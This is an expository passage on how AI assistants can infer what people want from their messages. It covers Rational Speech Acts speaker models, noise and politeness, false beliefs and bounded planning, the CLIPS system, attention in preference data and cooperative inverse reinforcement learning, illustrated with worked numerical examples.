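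The comparison may make the theory look slightly better than it is, because a machine that must rephrase a plain remark in ten new ways will soon produce unusual wordings. Overall, though, human and generated endings did not differ significantly in surprisal. The study also covers only one kind of choice, in one language. Still, it suggests that a cost based on familiarity fits people better than the fixed cost per word that *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) uses for its artificial speakers.

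Utting and colleagues assume that all the paraphrases convey the meaning equally well, so their speaker model contains only cost:

P(u) ∝ exp(−β × cost(u))

In the Rational Speech Acts speaker, the same cost competes with informativeness. If the cost of a message is its surprisal, the speaker equation becomes:

S₁(u | object) ∝ [L₀(object | u) × p(u)]^β

Here p(u) is how common the wording u is. People use a stock phrase for many different goals because it comes to mind first, so the listener learns less from it about which goal the speaker has.

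The effort of producing a word can undo the ideal inference even if Alice chooses perfectly. Suppose "round" takes more effort than "red", perhaps because the word escapes her for a moment. For the circle, "round" is more informative than "red" by log 1 − log ½, or about 0.69. If the extra effort is greater than 0.69, her best message for the circle is "red". Bob then hears "red" for both red objects and can't tell them apart. At β = 4, an extra effort of 0.5 lowers the probability of the triangle given "red" from 0.93 to 0.74.

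When a shape word and a colour word were equally informative, 70% of Sikos and colleagues' speakers chose the shape word, perhaps because a noun is the more natural way to name a thing. If the Boltzmann rule treats this preference as a difference in cost, then β × (difference in cost) is about 0.85. The 70% figure doesn't determine either factor separately, because a large cost difference with careless choice (low β) would produce the same result as a small one with careful choice (high β).

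People also put in more effort when they think the listener needs it. In a long review of experiments, the theoretical paper *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) describes a study in which people reused a computer's words more often when its start-up screen made it seem basic rather than advanced. People may therefore write terser messages to a system that looks clever.

### Saying more than is needed

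Speakers often mention a colour the listener doesn't need, such as asking for "the red mug" when there is only one mug, and they add unneeded colours more readily than unneeded sizes. Saving effort can't explain this. If word meanings are all-or-nothing, a Rational Speech Acts speaker has no reason to mention the colour, since "mug" already identifies the object and the extra word only adds effort.

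In *When Redundancy Is Useful* (2020), Judith Degen and colleagues let words fit objects by degrees. Suppose "round" fits the circle to degree 0.9 and the other two objects to degree 0.1, because Bob might misjudge the shape, while "red" fits red objects to degree 0.95 and blue ones to degree 0.05. When Alice uses both words, the model multiplies their degrees. A literal listener who hears "round" gives the circle a probability of 0.82. Hearing "red and round" raises that to 0.90, although "red" would add nothing if the meanings were exact.

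The second word adds about 0.09 to the speaker's utility, before subtracting the effort of saying it. Alice should include it whenever that effort, in the same units, is less than 0.09, as it may well be for a colour word that comes to mind without effort. A vaguer word adds less. If "red" were as debatable as "small" often is, with degrees of 0.8 and 0.2, including it would raise the probability only to 0.88. This gives a reason why people add colours more freely than sizes.

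When a speaker often uses redundant words, a listener can infer less from a modifier. "Pick up the tall cup" usually suggests that there is also a short cup, and listeners look at the tall cup sooner when they can see a short one. In an experiment that Wu and Cai review, this effect disappeared when the speaker kept giving redundant descriptions and mislabelling objects, and the experimenters had said that the speaker had an impairment affecting language. An AI system should likewise avoid inferring a contrast from every modifier. Someone who asks for "a hotel room with a bed" isn't implying that they have been offered rooms without one.

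### Slips and mishearing

The speakers modelled so far say only things that are true or roughly fit, so these models don't allow for slips of the tongue or mishearing. A noisy channel model covers both by separating the message a person intended from the message that arrived.

Wu and Cai use a simple version. With probability Φ, which they call fidelity, the words come out close to the usual form for the intended meaning. Otherwise they come out as something unrelated. If Alice is otherwise ideal, the probability that Bob receives message u is:

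P(u | object) = Φ × [u is the best message for the object] + (1 − Φ) / 3

At Φ = 0.9, Bob receives "red" with probability 0.93 if Alice has the triangle and 0.03 if she has the square. The word now favours the triangle over the square by 28 to 1, whereas before it ruled the square out, so Bob's prior can outweigh it. Suppose Alice has the square nine times in ten and each of the two red objects one time in twenty. On receiving "red", Bob gives the triangle a probability of 0.60 and the square 0.38. At Φ = 0.6, he gives the square 0.73 and concludes that something went wrong.

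People do treat unreliable speakers this way. In one experiment Wu and Cai describe, listeners heard implausible sentences such as "the mother gave the candle the daughter". They more often took this to mean that the daughter got the candle when the speaker had a strong foreign accent. But the accent mattered only when one small change, such as restoring a missing "to", would correct the sentence. In another study, readers who had seen a speaker swap words around were more likely to take "the oven cleaned the grandmother" to mean that the grandmother cleaned the oven than readers who had seen a variety of errors. A good channel model therefore needs to represent which slips a person tends to make as well as how often.

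Random noise can also make any two words harder to tell apart, while a blurred distinction affects only similar ones. If a speaker sometimes substitutes an unrelated word, even "ship" and "elephant" become harder to tell apart. An accent that merges two vowels makes "ship" sound like "sheep" but leaves "elephant" clear. Typing similarly leads to confusion between letters that are next to each other on the keyboard.

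Missing words can matter more. Suppose a user types "delete the photos I need". If people want to delete unneeded photos a thousand times as often as ones they need, and leave out the "don't" in one of every 200 such requests, the odds are about 5 to 1 that this user left it out. Those odds are a strong reason not to take the sentence literally, but they don't justify deleting anything without asking.

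Low fidelity also weakens inferences about what the speaker didn't say. Readers found a sentence like "some people have noses with two nostrils" more sensible when they believed a non-native speaker had written it, presumably because they no longer took "some" as a deliberate alternative to "all". Wu and Cai chose the values in their worked examples for illustration and did not fit them to data, so the experiments support the direction of these effects more than the exact formula.

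Leon Bergen and Noah Goodman had earlier built noise into the Rational Speech Acts framework in *The Strategic Use of Noise in Pragmatic Reasoning* (2015). In a model of this kind, Alice also knows that words can be lost or received wrongly, which gives her a reason to stress or repeat the most important one, so a word that looks redundant may be there to protect against such errors.

### Aims besides informing

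Some people choose a less informative message on purpose. Asked about a friend's poem, they may say that it "wasn't terrible". Erica Yoon and colleagues modelled such remarks in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (2020) by giving the speaker a weighted sum of utilities:

U(u) = w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × self-presentation − cost(u)

Informativeness is the standard term in these models, and kindness is how good the listener will feel about what they come to believe. Self-presentation is how much the speaker will seem both honest and kind, which helps explain the roundabout wording. Saying "it wasn't terrible" spares the poet's feelings and shows that the speaker is trying to, without the lie of saying "it was wonderful".

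An example with made-up utilities shows how this affects an inference. An assistant has drafted a letter and the user comments on it. If the draft is good, "looks good" is both informative and kind, so it has utility 1, and "needs work" has utility 0. If the draft is poor, "needs work" is informative but unkind, and "looks good" is kind but uninformative. The weights on informativeness and kindness add up to 1, and β is 4. Before the user comments, the assistant considers the draft equally likely to be good or poor.

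| Weight on informing | P(good \| "looks good") | P(poor \| "needs work") |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.87 |

Politeness makes praise much weaker evidence but leaves criticism fairly strong. Lowering a single β couldn't reproduce this, because in this example it would weaken both equally. An assistant that models a polite user as a careless one will therefore discount complaints it should take seriously.

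The weights depend on the person and the occasion. Many people feel less need to spare a machine's feelings than a friend's, so a system shouldn't use weights from conversations between people without checking that they still fit. Speakers can also have aims that the list leaves out, such as making a joke, or telling the truth even when something false would serve the listener better.

### Does the ideal speaker fail, or only need more terms?

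The ideal speaker doesn't describe people accurately, since it makes Bob certain in cases where speakers' measured behaviour would leave him about 87% sure. Its central idea, that speakers prefer more informative words, has better support. In the reference games, speakers chose a clearly more informative word most of the time when one was available, and every model above keeps that tendency and adds something to it.

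Adding terms brings a danger of its own. The Boltzmann rule can reproduce any behaviour at all if the modeller may choose the utilities freely. Take any pattern in which every message has some chance of being sent for every goal, and set:

U(u, goal) = (1/β) × log P(u | goal)

The rule then produces exactly that pattern. Inventing a cost or a social aim to fit each surprising message doesn't explain the messages or help the modeller predict the next one.

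Even modest flexibility can make different models hard to tell apart. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that two models with different formulas fitted the same listeners almost equally well. One used a single round of reasoning with β = 0.9 and had a correlation of 0.98, while the other used five rounds with β = 1.2 and had a correlation of 0.97. These fits don't show how many rounds of reasoning the listeners used.

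The three-object game has the same problem, but it also shows a way to solve it. Bob is equally confident that "red" means the triangle under each speaker model in the next table. The last two columns show how many times Alice says "red" for each time she says "not a pipe".

| Speaker model | P(triangle \| "red") | P(square \| "not a pipe") | Ratio for the triangle | Ratio for the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
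| Ideal, but random half the time (ε = 0.5) | 0.82 | 0.71 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Noisier choice (β = 2.3), no costs | 0.82 | 0.74 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| β = 4, and "round" costs 0.33 extra | 0.82 | 0.83 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

A researcher who looked only at how Bob should read "red" couldn't choose between them. But "red" is equally informative about the triangle and the circle, and so is "not a pipe". So if the cost of a message doesn't depend on the object, the speaker must use the two messages in the same ratio for both objects, whatever the costs and β are. If a speaker says "red" three times as often as "not a pipe" for the triangle, but equally often for the circle, every model with such costs is wrong.

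Researchers can also check whether a term is justified in other ways. They can measure it separately before using it, as Utting and colleagues did by taking surprisal from a language model. They can also compare models by how well each predicted the data in advance, which penalises a model that could have fitted almost anything. When Franke and Degen did this, their speaker data favoured a simple model with 95% one-step speakers over the full mixture by about 4 to 1, but favoured the mixture by about 250 to 1 when the simple model put the share at 99%. Their listener data overwhelmingly favoured the mixture, even over the 95% version. The extra levels are therefore necessary for listeners but make a small correction for speakers.

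All these tests rely on the experimenter knowing which object the speaker meant. An AI system interpreting a request has only the message, so it has to infer both the person's goal and their habits of speech from the same few words.

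## What if the speaker is mistaken about the world, the plan or the AI?

A visitor to a university building writes to a navigation assistant, "Take me to the library through the courtyard door," but the door is locked. The visitor wanted to reach the library, believed the door was open, and planned a route through it. The message describes that route accurately, so the mistake is in the visitor's belief about the door, not in the wording.

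The speaker models described so far go directly from a goal to a message. A model that allows for this kind of mistake puts a belief and a plan in between:

P(u | goal) = Σ P(belief | goal) × P(plan | goal, belief) × P(u | plan, belief)

The sum runs over every combination of belief and plan the person might have. Effort, politeness and slips of the tongue affect the last factor, the probability of the words given the person's plan. Bayes' rule then works as before.

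### The locked door in numbers

Suppose nine out of ten people who ask for the library want to get there quickly. The tenth is a caretaker with a key, who wants to look at the lock on a door along the way. The assistant knows that this door, which leads to a short cut, is locked, but 60% of the hurried visitors think it is open. Those who think it is open plan to use it with probability 0.8, since some of them don't think of the short cut. Those who know it is locked plan to use it with probability 0.01, out of absent-mindedness. A hurried visitor who plans to use the door mentions it half the time and otherwise just asks for the library. The caretaker always plans to stop at the door, and mentions it with probability 0.9.

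| Goal and prior | Belief about the door | Plans to use it | Mentions it | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive quickly, 0.9 | Open, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.216 | 0.70 |
| Arrive quickly, 0.9 | Locked, 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Inspect the lock, 0.1 | Locked, 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.29 |

The person is in a hurry with a probability of 0.71, and if so is almost certainly wrong about the door. An assistant that assumed everyone knew what it knew would rule out the first row, lower the probability that the person is in a hurry to 0.05, and confidently send a mistaken visitor to a locked door.

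The answer depends heavily on how common the mistake is. If the door had been locked for years and only 5% of hurried visitors thought it was open, the probability that this person was in a hurry would be 0.20. The assistant therefore needs to know what people tend to get wrong, and it can't learn that from one message.

### False beliefs and changes of mind

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that infers a person's preferences and errors together from their actions. The same reasoning applies to messages. In the paper's example, a person walks around a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. From the person's route, the model computes a joint posterior over how much they like each place, which places they think are open, how noisy their choices are, and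 whether they give in to temptation.

In one case, the person takes a long route to the café, past a noodle shop that is closed. If they knew it was closed, the route is puzzling and gives no evidence about how much they like noodles. But they may have thought it was open, gone there for noodles and settled for the café when they found it shut. This explanation requires both the false belief and a liking for noodles, because someone who didn't care for noodles would have had no reason to go that way.

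The model also covers people whose preferences change as a reward gets closer. Under hyperbolic discounting, a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how impatient they are. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person takes $100 today. But they would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, and they change their mind when the thirtieth day comes. In the restaurant example, someone who doesn't foresee such a change takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in, while someone who foresees it takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

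Evans and colleagues compared the model with people's judgements of the same walks. When 120 people knew that the walker had all the facts, they rated temptation as the best explanation. When the researchers didn't say what the walker knew, false beliefs and simple preferences did better than temptation, both in the model and in the explanations people wrote. Another 50 people saw someone choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. The margin of error was 7 points, so the participants may have been evenly split. Still, their answers gave little support to a model without temptation, which implies that the person prefers doughnuts.

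These comparisons test whether the model's inferences match people's, and people could be wrong about the walker too. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard. The model also treats the preference a person would have without discounting as their real one. A user who orders doughnuts at night and asks for help avoiding them in the morning is sincere both times. The model can account for the conflict between the two requests, but the data can't settle which one should count, because that is a question about values.

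Uncertainty about the facts can also help an observer infer a person's preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no decisions in which a person's preferences are how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other. These preferences are easier to identify when the decision is more uncertain, even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

For example, suppose the route through the courtyard door takes 3 minutes if the door is open and 10 if it is locked and the visitor has to turn back, while the main corridor always takes 6. Visitors who are sure the door is open will ask for that route however they feel about delays. A visitor who thinks there is an even chance faces an average of 6.5 minutes through the door. If they ask for it anyway, they either dislike the corridor or care more about possibly saving 3 minutes than about possibly losing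 4. The assistant can learn this only if it knows how sure the visitor was.

### Plans that stop short

Someone who has all the facts right may still plan badly, because thinking far ahead takes effort. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people as planning a little, acting on the result, and then planning again. The person searches through possible moves until they reach a randomly drawn limit on how many positions they can examine, then heads for a promising position found during the search. When they get there, or something unexpected happens, they search again with a new random limit. With the paper's standard settings, the limit averages about 40 positions.

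The observer keeps a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it, and gives less weight to guesses that no longer fit what the person does. The total weight of the guesses that share a goal gives an approximate posterior for that goal.

One of the test games is a maze with three gems, in which each key opens one door and is then used up. In one example, a player who wants the blue gem uses a key on the nearest door without first collecting two keys that the route requires, and gets stuck. The method still infers that the player wanted the blue gem, because it treats the wasted key as part of a short-sighted plan. A model with Boltzmann noise in every move has to treat bad moves as separate slips, and under that model people are fairly likely to undo what they have just done.

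Eight people in a pilot study judged the goals behind ten such paths, six of which involved poor or failed plans. The method's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with their average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann method. In a larger test on simulated players, the method ranked the right gem first 74% of the time after three quarters of a path. A Boltzmann method scored 33%, no better than guessing among three gems, because its calculations failed to converge. A version of the Boltzmann method that was given the paths in advance scored 80%. Much of the new method's advantage in accuracy therefore comes from needing less computation.

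The simulated players who planned badly also planned in the way the method assumes, which made the test easier. But on paths from five real people, the method ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a game of spelling words with blocks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only short lists of final goals, whereas people pursue goals within larger goals. This matters for requests, because people often ask for the next step of a plan they haven't finished making. Someone who asks the way to the courtyard may not have planned beyond it, and an assistant that treats the courtyard as their final goal will leave them at a locked door.

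### Options the person never considered

People also save effort by leaving things out of their picture of the situation. Mark Ho and colleagues call such a simplified picture a construal, and in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) they propose that people choose one by weighing its usefulness against its complexity. One version of the idea defines the value of a construal as:

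value = how well the resulting plan works in reality − number of objects in the construal

A driver overtaking a car needs to think about that car and any car in the passing lane. Thinking about a car parked at the roadside as well would add complexity without improving the plan. In the experiments, people solved mazes, and the model's predictions helped explain which obstacles they were aware of and could later remember.

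If a person's construal of a situation leaves out something that matters, their choices can suggest a preference they don't have. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) describe a walker who would rather get coffee from a bakery than from a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through a building, and the walker doesn't realise the building is unlocked. The walker goes to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes the walker knew the building was unlocked concludes that the walker prefers the restaurant.

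Rane and colleagues tested two methods on simulated walkers in mazes with similar hidden short cuts. The first method inferred only what the walker wanted, while the second also inferred whether the walker knew about the short cuts. When the walker didn't know about them and could reach the preferred goal in only one of three mazes, the first method picked the wrong goal with high confidence and the second picked the right one. When 100 people judged these walkers, their answers were much closer to the second method's.

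Messages can mislead in the same way. Suppose there is also a footbridge to the library, which takes 4 minutes, and a user asks for the slower corridor. One person in ten dislikes heights, and these people ask for the corridor with probability 0.9. Other people ask for it with probability 0.1 if they know about the bridge and 0.9 if they don't. An assistant that assumes everyone knows about the bridge raises its probability that the user dislikes heights from 0.10 to 0.50. If only 30% of people know about it, the correct probability is 0.13. The assistant has then learned almost nothing about whether the user dislikes heights, so it should mention the bridge.

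### What the speaker assumes about the AI

The visitor at the locked door may also be mistaken about what the assistant can do. Suppose half of the hurried visitors who know the door is locked think the assistant can open it remotely, and that this half plan and word their requests just like visitors who think the door is open. The probability that the user knows the door is locked but expects the assistant to open it is then 0.19, and the probability that they are in a hurry rises to 0.76. Replying "The door is locked" doesn't help a user who already knows this and expects the assistant to open it. The assistant needs to explain that it can't open doors.

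Users can also be wrong about what the assistant knows. If it suggests a route through the courtyard, a visitor who thinks it has live information about every door will assume the courtyard door is open. Someone who thinks it remembers last week's conversation may ask for "the usual room" and leave out the number. People may also misjudge how many later decisions the AI will base on one message.

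Most formal models leave out such misunderstandings by assuming complete common ground, meaning that the speaker and listener know all the relevant facts about each other's assumptions. Hao, Jhaveri and Shafto (2023), in *Common Ground in Cooperative Communication*, prove that under this assumption, communication between two people reduces to one person communicating with themselves. Their analysis covers the Rational Speech Acts framework and several models from robotics and education.

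One approach replaces complete common ground with two sets of codes, one for the speaker and one for the listener. A code is a way of pairing messages with meanings, and each set contains the codes that are possible given what that person knows and assumes about the other. The smaller the sets, the stronger the assumptions the two make about each other. If the sets overlap, the speaker and listener can end up using the same code. Otherwise, their codes can only come close to matching.

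Hao and colleagues tested the framework with neural networks that learned to send and interpret signals. In simulations with 100 signals, the networks recovered meanings less accurately and used fewer of the signals when they started from more varied codes. In a simpler setting with a finite list of meanings, a wider spread of starting points improved communication, so weaker common ground did not always make communication worse in these simulations. The framework takes the two sets as given. Hao and colleagues describe how people establish common ground as a separate problem that has to be solved first, and an assistant talking to a new user faces that problem.

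### CLIPS: from joint plans to instructions

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, combined planning and language in a working system called CLIPS. It assumes that a person who gives an instruction has a plan for both of them and is describing part of it. In one version of the gem maze, a person walks toward some doors and says "Can you pass me the red key?", although there are several red keys. CLIPS works out which one they mean as follows:

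1. It lists the possible goals, which are four gems in this maze, and gives them equal probability.
2. For each goal, a planner works out what the person and the assistant should each do. It searches ahead from the current position up to a limit, then uses the Boltzmann rule to give cheaper joint actions a higher probability. CLIPS treats β as unknown and starts with a range of values.
3. CLIPS runs each joint plan forward, picks out the important actions, such as handing over a key, and forms possible commands from small random subsets of them.
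4. A language model, given a few examples of commands and matching sentences, estimates how likely the person's actual words are for each command. Adding up over the commands gives P(u | plan) = Σ P(u | command) × P(command | plan).
5. CLIPS updates the probability of each goal and plan using the person's words and movements, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that remain possible.

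The update in the last step leaves out the assistant's own actions. If the assistant had stood still so far and counted that as part of the person's plan, it would conclude that the person's goal required no help.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems in the maze and 25 in VirtualHome, a simulated household. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to infer that the person needs three of each. In one maze problem, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach their gem, and CLIPS fetches both.

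The next table gives the average probability each method assigned to the true goal, followed by the method's precision, which is the share of the help it chose that was among the best options. The figures for people come from 100 participants who each judged 15 of the maze problems.

| Method | Maze: true goal | Maze: precision | Household: true goal | Household: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
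| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Movements only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Literal listener (better version) | – | 0.65 | – | 0.64 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | – |

CLIPS did better than the average participant in the maze. Its judgements correlated with people's average judgements at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for how to help. Plans from the other methods took between 1.26 and 1.68 times as long in the maze. Words alone were enough to choose the right help in most maze problems, but combining them with movements made a large difference in the household problems.

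These results date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-4V also saw only the final frame of each scene, while the participants saw an animation. Its low score is therefore weak evidence of how current models would perform. The researchers wrote the test problems, basing them on how people had communicated in exploratory studies. A simulated person carried out the rest of each plan.

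CLIPS has no separate term for what the person believes. It works out the person's plan from the true state of the world, so it would treat our visitor as someone who knew the door was locked. Its simulated person is also a strong planner. In the maze, each search could examine up to about 262,000 positions, compared with an average of about 40 in the 2020 model.

CLIPS also can't ask questions, which would save time in the locked-door example. A hurried visitor takes 10 minutes if sent to the door and 6 if sent by the corridor. The caretaker takes 3 minutes through the door, or 7 by the corridor and back to the lock. With the original posterior probability of 0.71 that the person is a hurried visitor, the door route takes 8.0 minutes on average and the corridor 6.3, so CLIPS's rule for choosing actions would pick the corridor. But if a question takes half a minute and the answer settles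 which route the person needs, asking first reduces the average to 5.6 minutes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest adding clarifying questions, and note that listing every goal, plan and command becomes impractical as their number grows.

### Limited attention

Research since CLIPS has looked more closely at what people fail to notice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) adds habits of attention to the construal model. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice by habit, while someone from southern California may overlook it. In the paper's example, a driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses one icy patch and avoids a more dangerous one. A driver with a strong tendency crosses both and risks hitting parked cars. Neither driver wants to skid, but an observer who assumed they had noticed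 the ice might conclude that they didn't mind it.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and tried to recover those habits from 125 drives each. They recovered a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so bad that drivers in the model usually attend to parked cars whatever their habits, so their driving gives little evidence of the habit. The method also worked on simulated drivers in road scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. Because all the drivers were simulated, these tests show that the method can recover such habits when people choose as the model assumes, but not that real drivers choose this way.

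Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, applies the same concern to the comparisons that developers use to train language models, in which people choose the better of two responses. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives each response a score and treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds that people will prefer one to the other. Xing's model adds attention:

log-odds = default + β × (difference in value on careful reflection)

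Here β varies between comparisons, depending on how easily people can see the difference. The default covers influences like the order of the responses or a familiar format. An even split can therefore mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that few people notice. If an assistant offers two routes and mentions only in small print that one goes through a locked door, users may choose the two routes equally often. Under the standard model, this would imply that the routes are equally good.

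Uneven attention can produce the wrong ranking even when most people choose correctly in every comparison. Suppose responses A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but B to C 88% of the time because C's faults are obvious next to B. The Bradley–Terry model then scores B above A, since B's large win over C outweighs A's two narrow wins. Collecting more of the same comparisons won't correct this. Low attention also makes each comparison less informative, so halving β roughly quadruples the minimum number of comparisons needed to tell which of two similar responses is better.

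Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes, excluding ties, on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. About 4.2% of the variation followed circular patterns, as in rock-paper-scissors, which no single set of scores can reproduce. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008). But the effect was small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The votes also combine many people and questions, so differences in taste or topic could produce the same pattern without any lapse of attention.

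Response times may help to separate a close choice from a poorly examined one. In an earlier experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The time taken for a single choice gave a little information about the size of the difference, although the choice itself gave almost none. Judging a plan is much harder than judging angles, and a quick answer could mean either that the choice was easy or that the person didn't look. An assistant could still use timing to catch obvious cases, such as a user approving a two-page itinerary within two seconds. That approval is very weak evidence that they are happy with every step.

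## How does a message become evidence about what a person values?

In the three-object game, Alice succeeds once Bob names the right object. A person who asks an assistant for a hotel succeeds only if the assistant books a good one, and correctly guessing what they want is just a step toward that. The assistant may also need the same information later, for trips the person hasn't mentioned. It therefore has to infer a reward function r instead of an object. Bayes' rule works as before, but the speaker model, P(u | r), now gives the probability that a person with reward function r sends message u. Alignment researchers have built several versions of this model, which differ mainly in what they assume the person is choosing.

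### A game with a shared payoff

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that this assumption rules out teaching. For example, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible won't show a watching robot where the spare coffee is.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a game for two players, a human and a robot (which can be any AI system). At each step both see the state of the world, both act, and both receive the same reward, R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ). The parameter θ represents what the human wants, and only the human knows it. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it by observing the human's actions. The rules don't require the human to teach the robot, but the human has a reason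 to do so because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both of them.

In one example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Someone with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples, so working alone they would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to this person, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of both, worth 50. By giving up 0.02 now, the person gains 4.1 later. The best strategy is therefore to make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas a person working alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

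The person is choosing a move, such as a message, in a joint plan with the robot, and the value of that move depends partly on what the robot does after seeing it.

The optimal solution to this game requires a perfectly rational human who has agreed on a strategy with the robot beforehand. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced this human with one who follows the Boltzmann rule:

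P(action | θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(action, θ))

Q is the total reward the pair can expect after that action, given the state of the world, the robot's current belief about θ and the robot's own move. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to the action. Q and the robot's inference depend on each other, so the solution is a fixed point, as in Wentworth's game. The human is called pedagogic because they consider the robot's inferences when they act, and the robot is called pragmatic because it expects them to.

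In the paper's cooking example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Salad also needs spinach, and soup needs the tomatoes puréed, which only the robot can do. On her second turn, the human waits. The pragmatic robot infers she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning sees the same moves but assumes she is acting as if the robot already knew the recipe, and it fails to work out what she wants.

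With four possible recipes, the pairs cooked the right one this often:

| Human | Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | Pragmatic-pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The humans here were simulated, and in the right-hand column they taught exactly as the robot expected. The gap shows what a pair gains when the human teaches and the robot expects teaching. If the person isn't teaching, a robot that expects it may misread what they value.

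There may also be more than one solution, as in the apple-and-pear case. Fisac and colleagues point out that a human could press a blue button to ask for a red object, if the robot interprets it that way. The literal meanings of words make one code the obvious starting point, but a pause while cooking has no literal meaning to start from.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made such games much easier to solve. The earlier method had to consider every rule that assigns the human an action for each possible goal, which means nearly ten million rules for five actions and ten goals. The new method works out the human's response directly from the robot's plan. It works with any model of the human in which choices depend on Q, including the Boltzmann model.

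These models still assume that the human knows what the robot currently believes. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, drop that assumption for their simulated human, who keeps 100 guesses about the robot's belief and reweights them by how well each predicts the robot's moves. Their method did better than three earlier ones in a cooking game and a grid game. However, the robot's own calculations replace the human's estimate with the robot's actual belief, so the robot still interprets people as though they knew what it believes.

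Li and colleagues also found that more rational humans weren't always easier to learn from. The robot never settled on a belief at β = 0.5, but it ended up less sure of the true preference at β = 10 than at β = 5. They suggest that highly rational people produce fewer teaching actions. The 2016 paper found a similar effect when it varied how rational the robot expected the human to be. If the robot expected near-perfect choices, many different reward functions predicted the same route across a grid, so the human couldn't use the route to show the robot which one was right.

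### Reward-rational choice

Solving a whole game is often more than an assistant needs in order to interpret one sentence. The framework of Jeon and colleagues, reward-rational choice, requires only two ingredients besides a prior and β. The choice set contains everything the person could have said or done instead. The grounding function, ψ, maps each option to the behaviours it describes, so that a reward function can score it. For language, ψ(u) spreads probability evenly over all the behaviours that fit the words, as though a literal listener picked one of them at random. The Boltzmann rule then becomes:

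P(u | r) = exp(β × average of r over ψ(u)) / Σ exp(β × average of r over ψ(u′))

The sum runs over every message u′ in the choice set. On this account, the person chooses among sets of behaviours, and the words are labels for those sets.

To illustrate the formula, suppose a person tells a robot "Do not go into the water" when it can stand still, walk around a pond to the far side, or wade through it. If the person wants the robot to reach the far side dry, walking around is worth 1, standing still 0 and wading −1. If they want it to stay where it is, standing still is worth 1, walking around 0 and wading −1.

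| Message | Behaviours that fit | Average reward if they want it across | Average reward if they want it still |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not go into the water" | Stand still, walk around | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Stay there" | Stand still | 0 | 1 |
| "Go across" | Walk around, wade | 0 | −0.5 |

The instruction scores 0.5 under both goals, so all the evidence about which goal the person has comes from the alternatives. At β = 4, a person who wants the robot across gives this instruction with probability 0.79, and a person who wants it still gives it with probability 0.12, because "stay there" would serve them better. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the robot is now 87% sure that it should cross. Without "stay there" in the choice set, that figure would be 47%, and the robot would have learned almost nothing.

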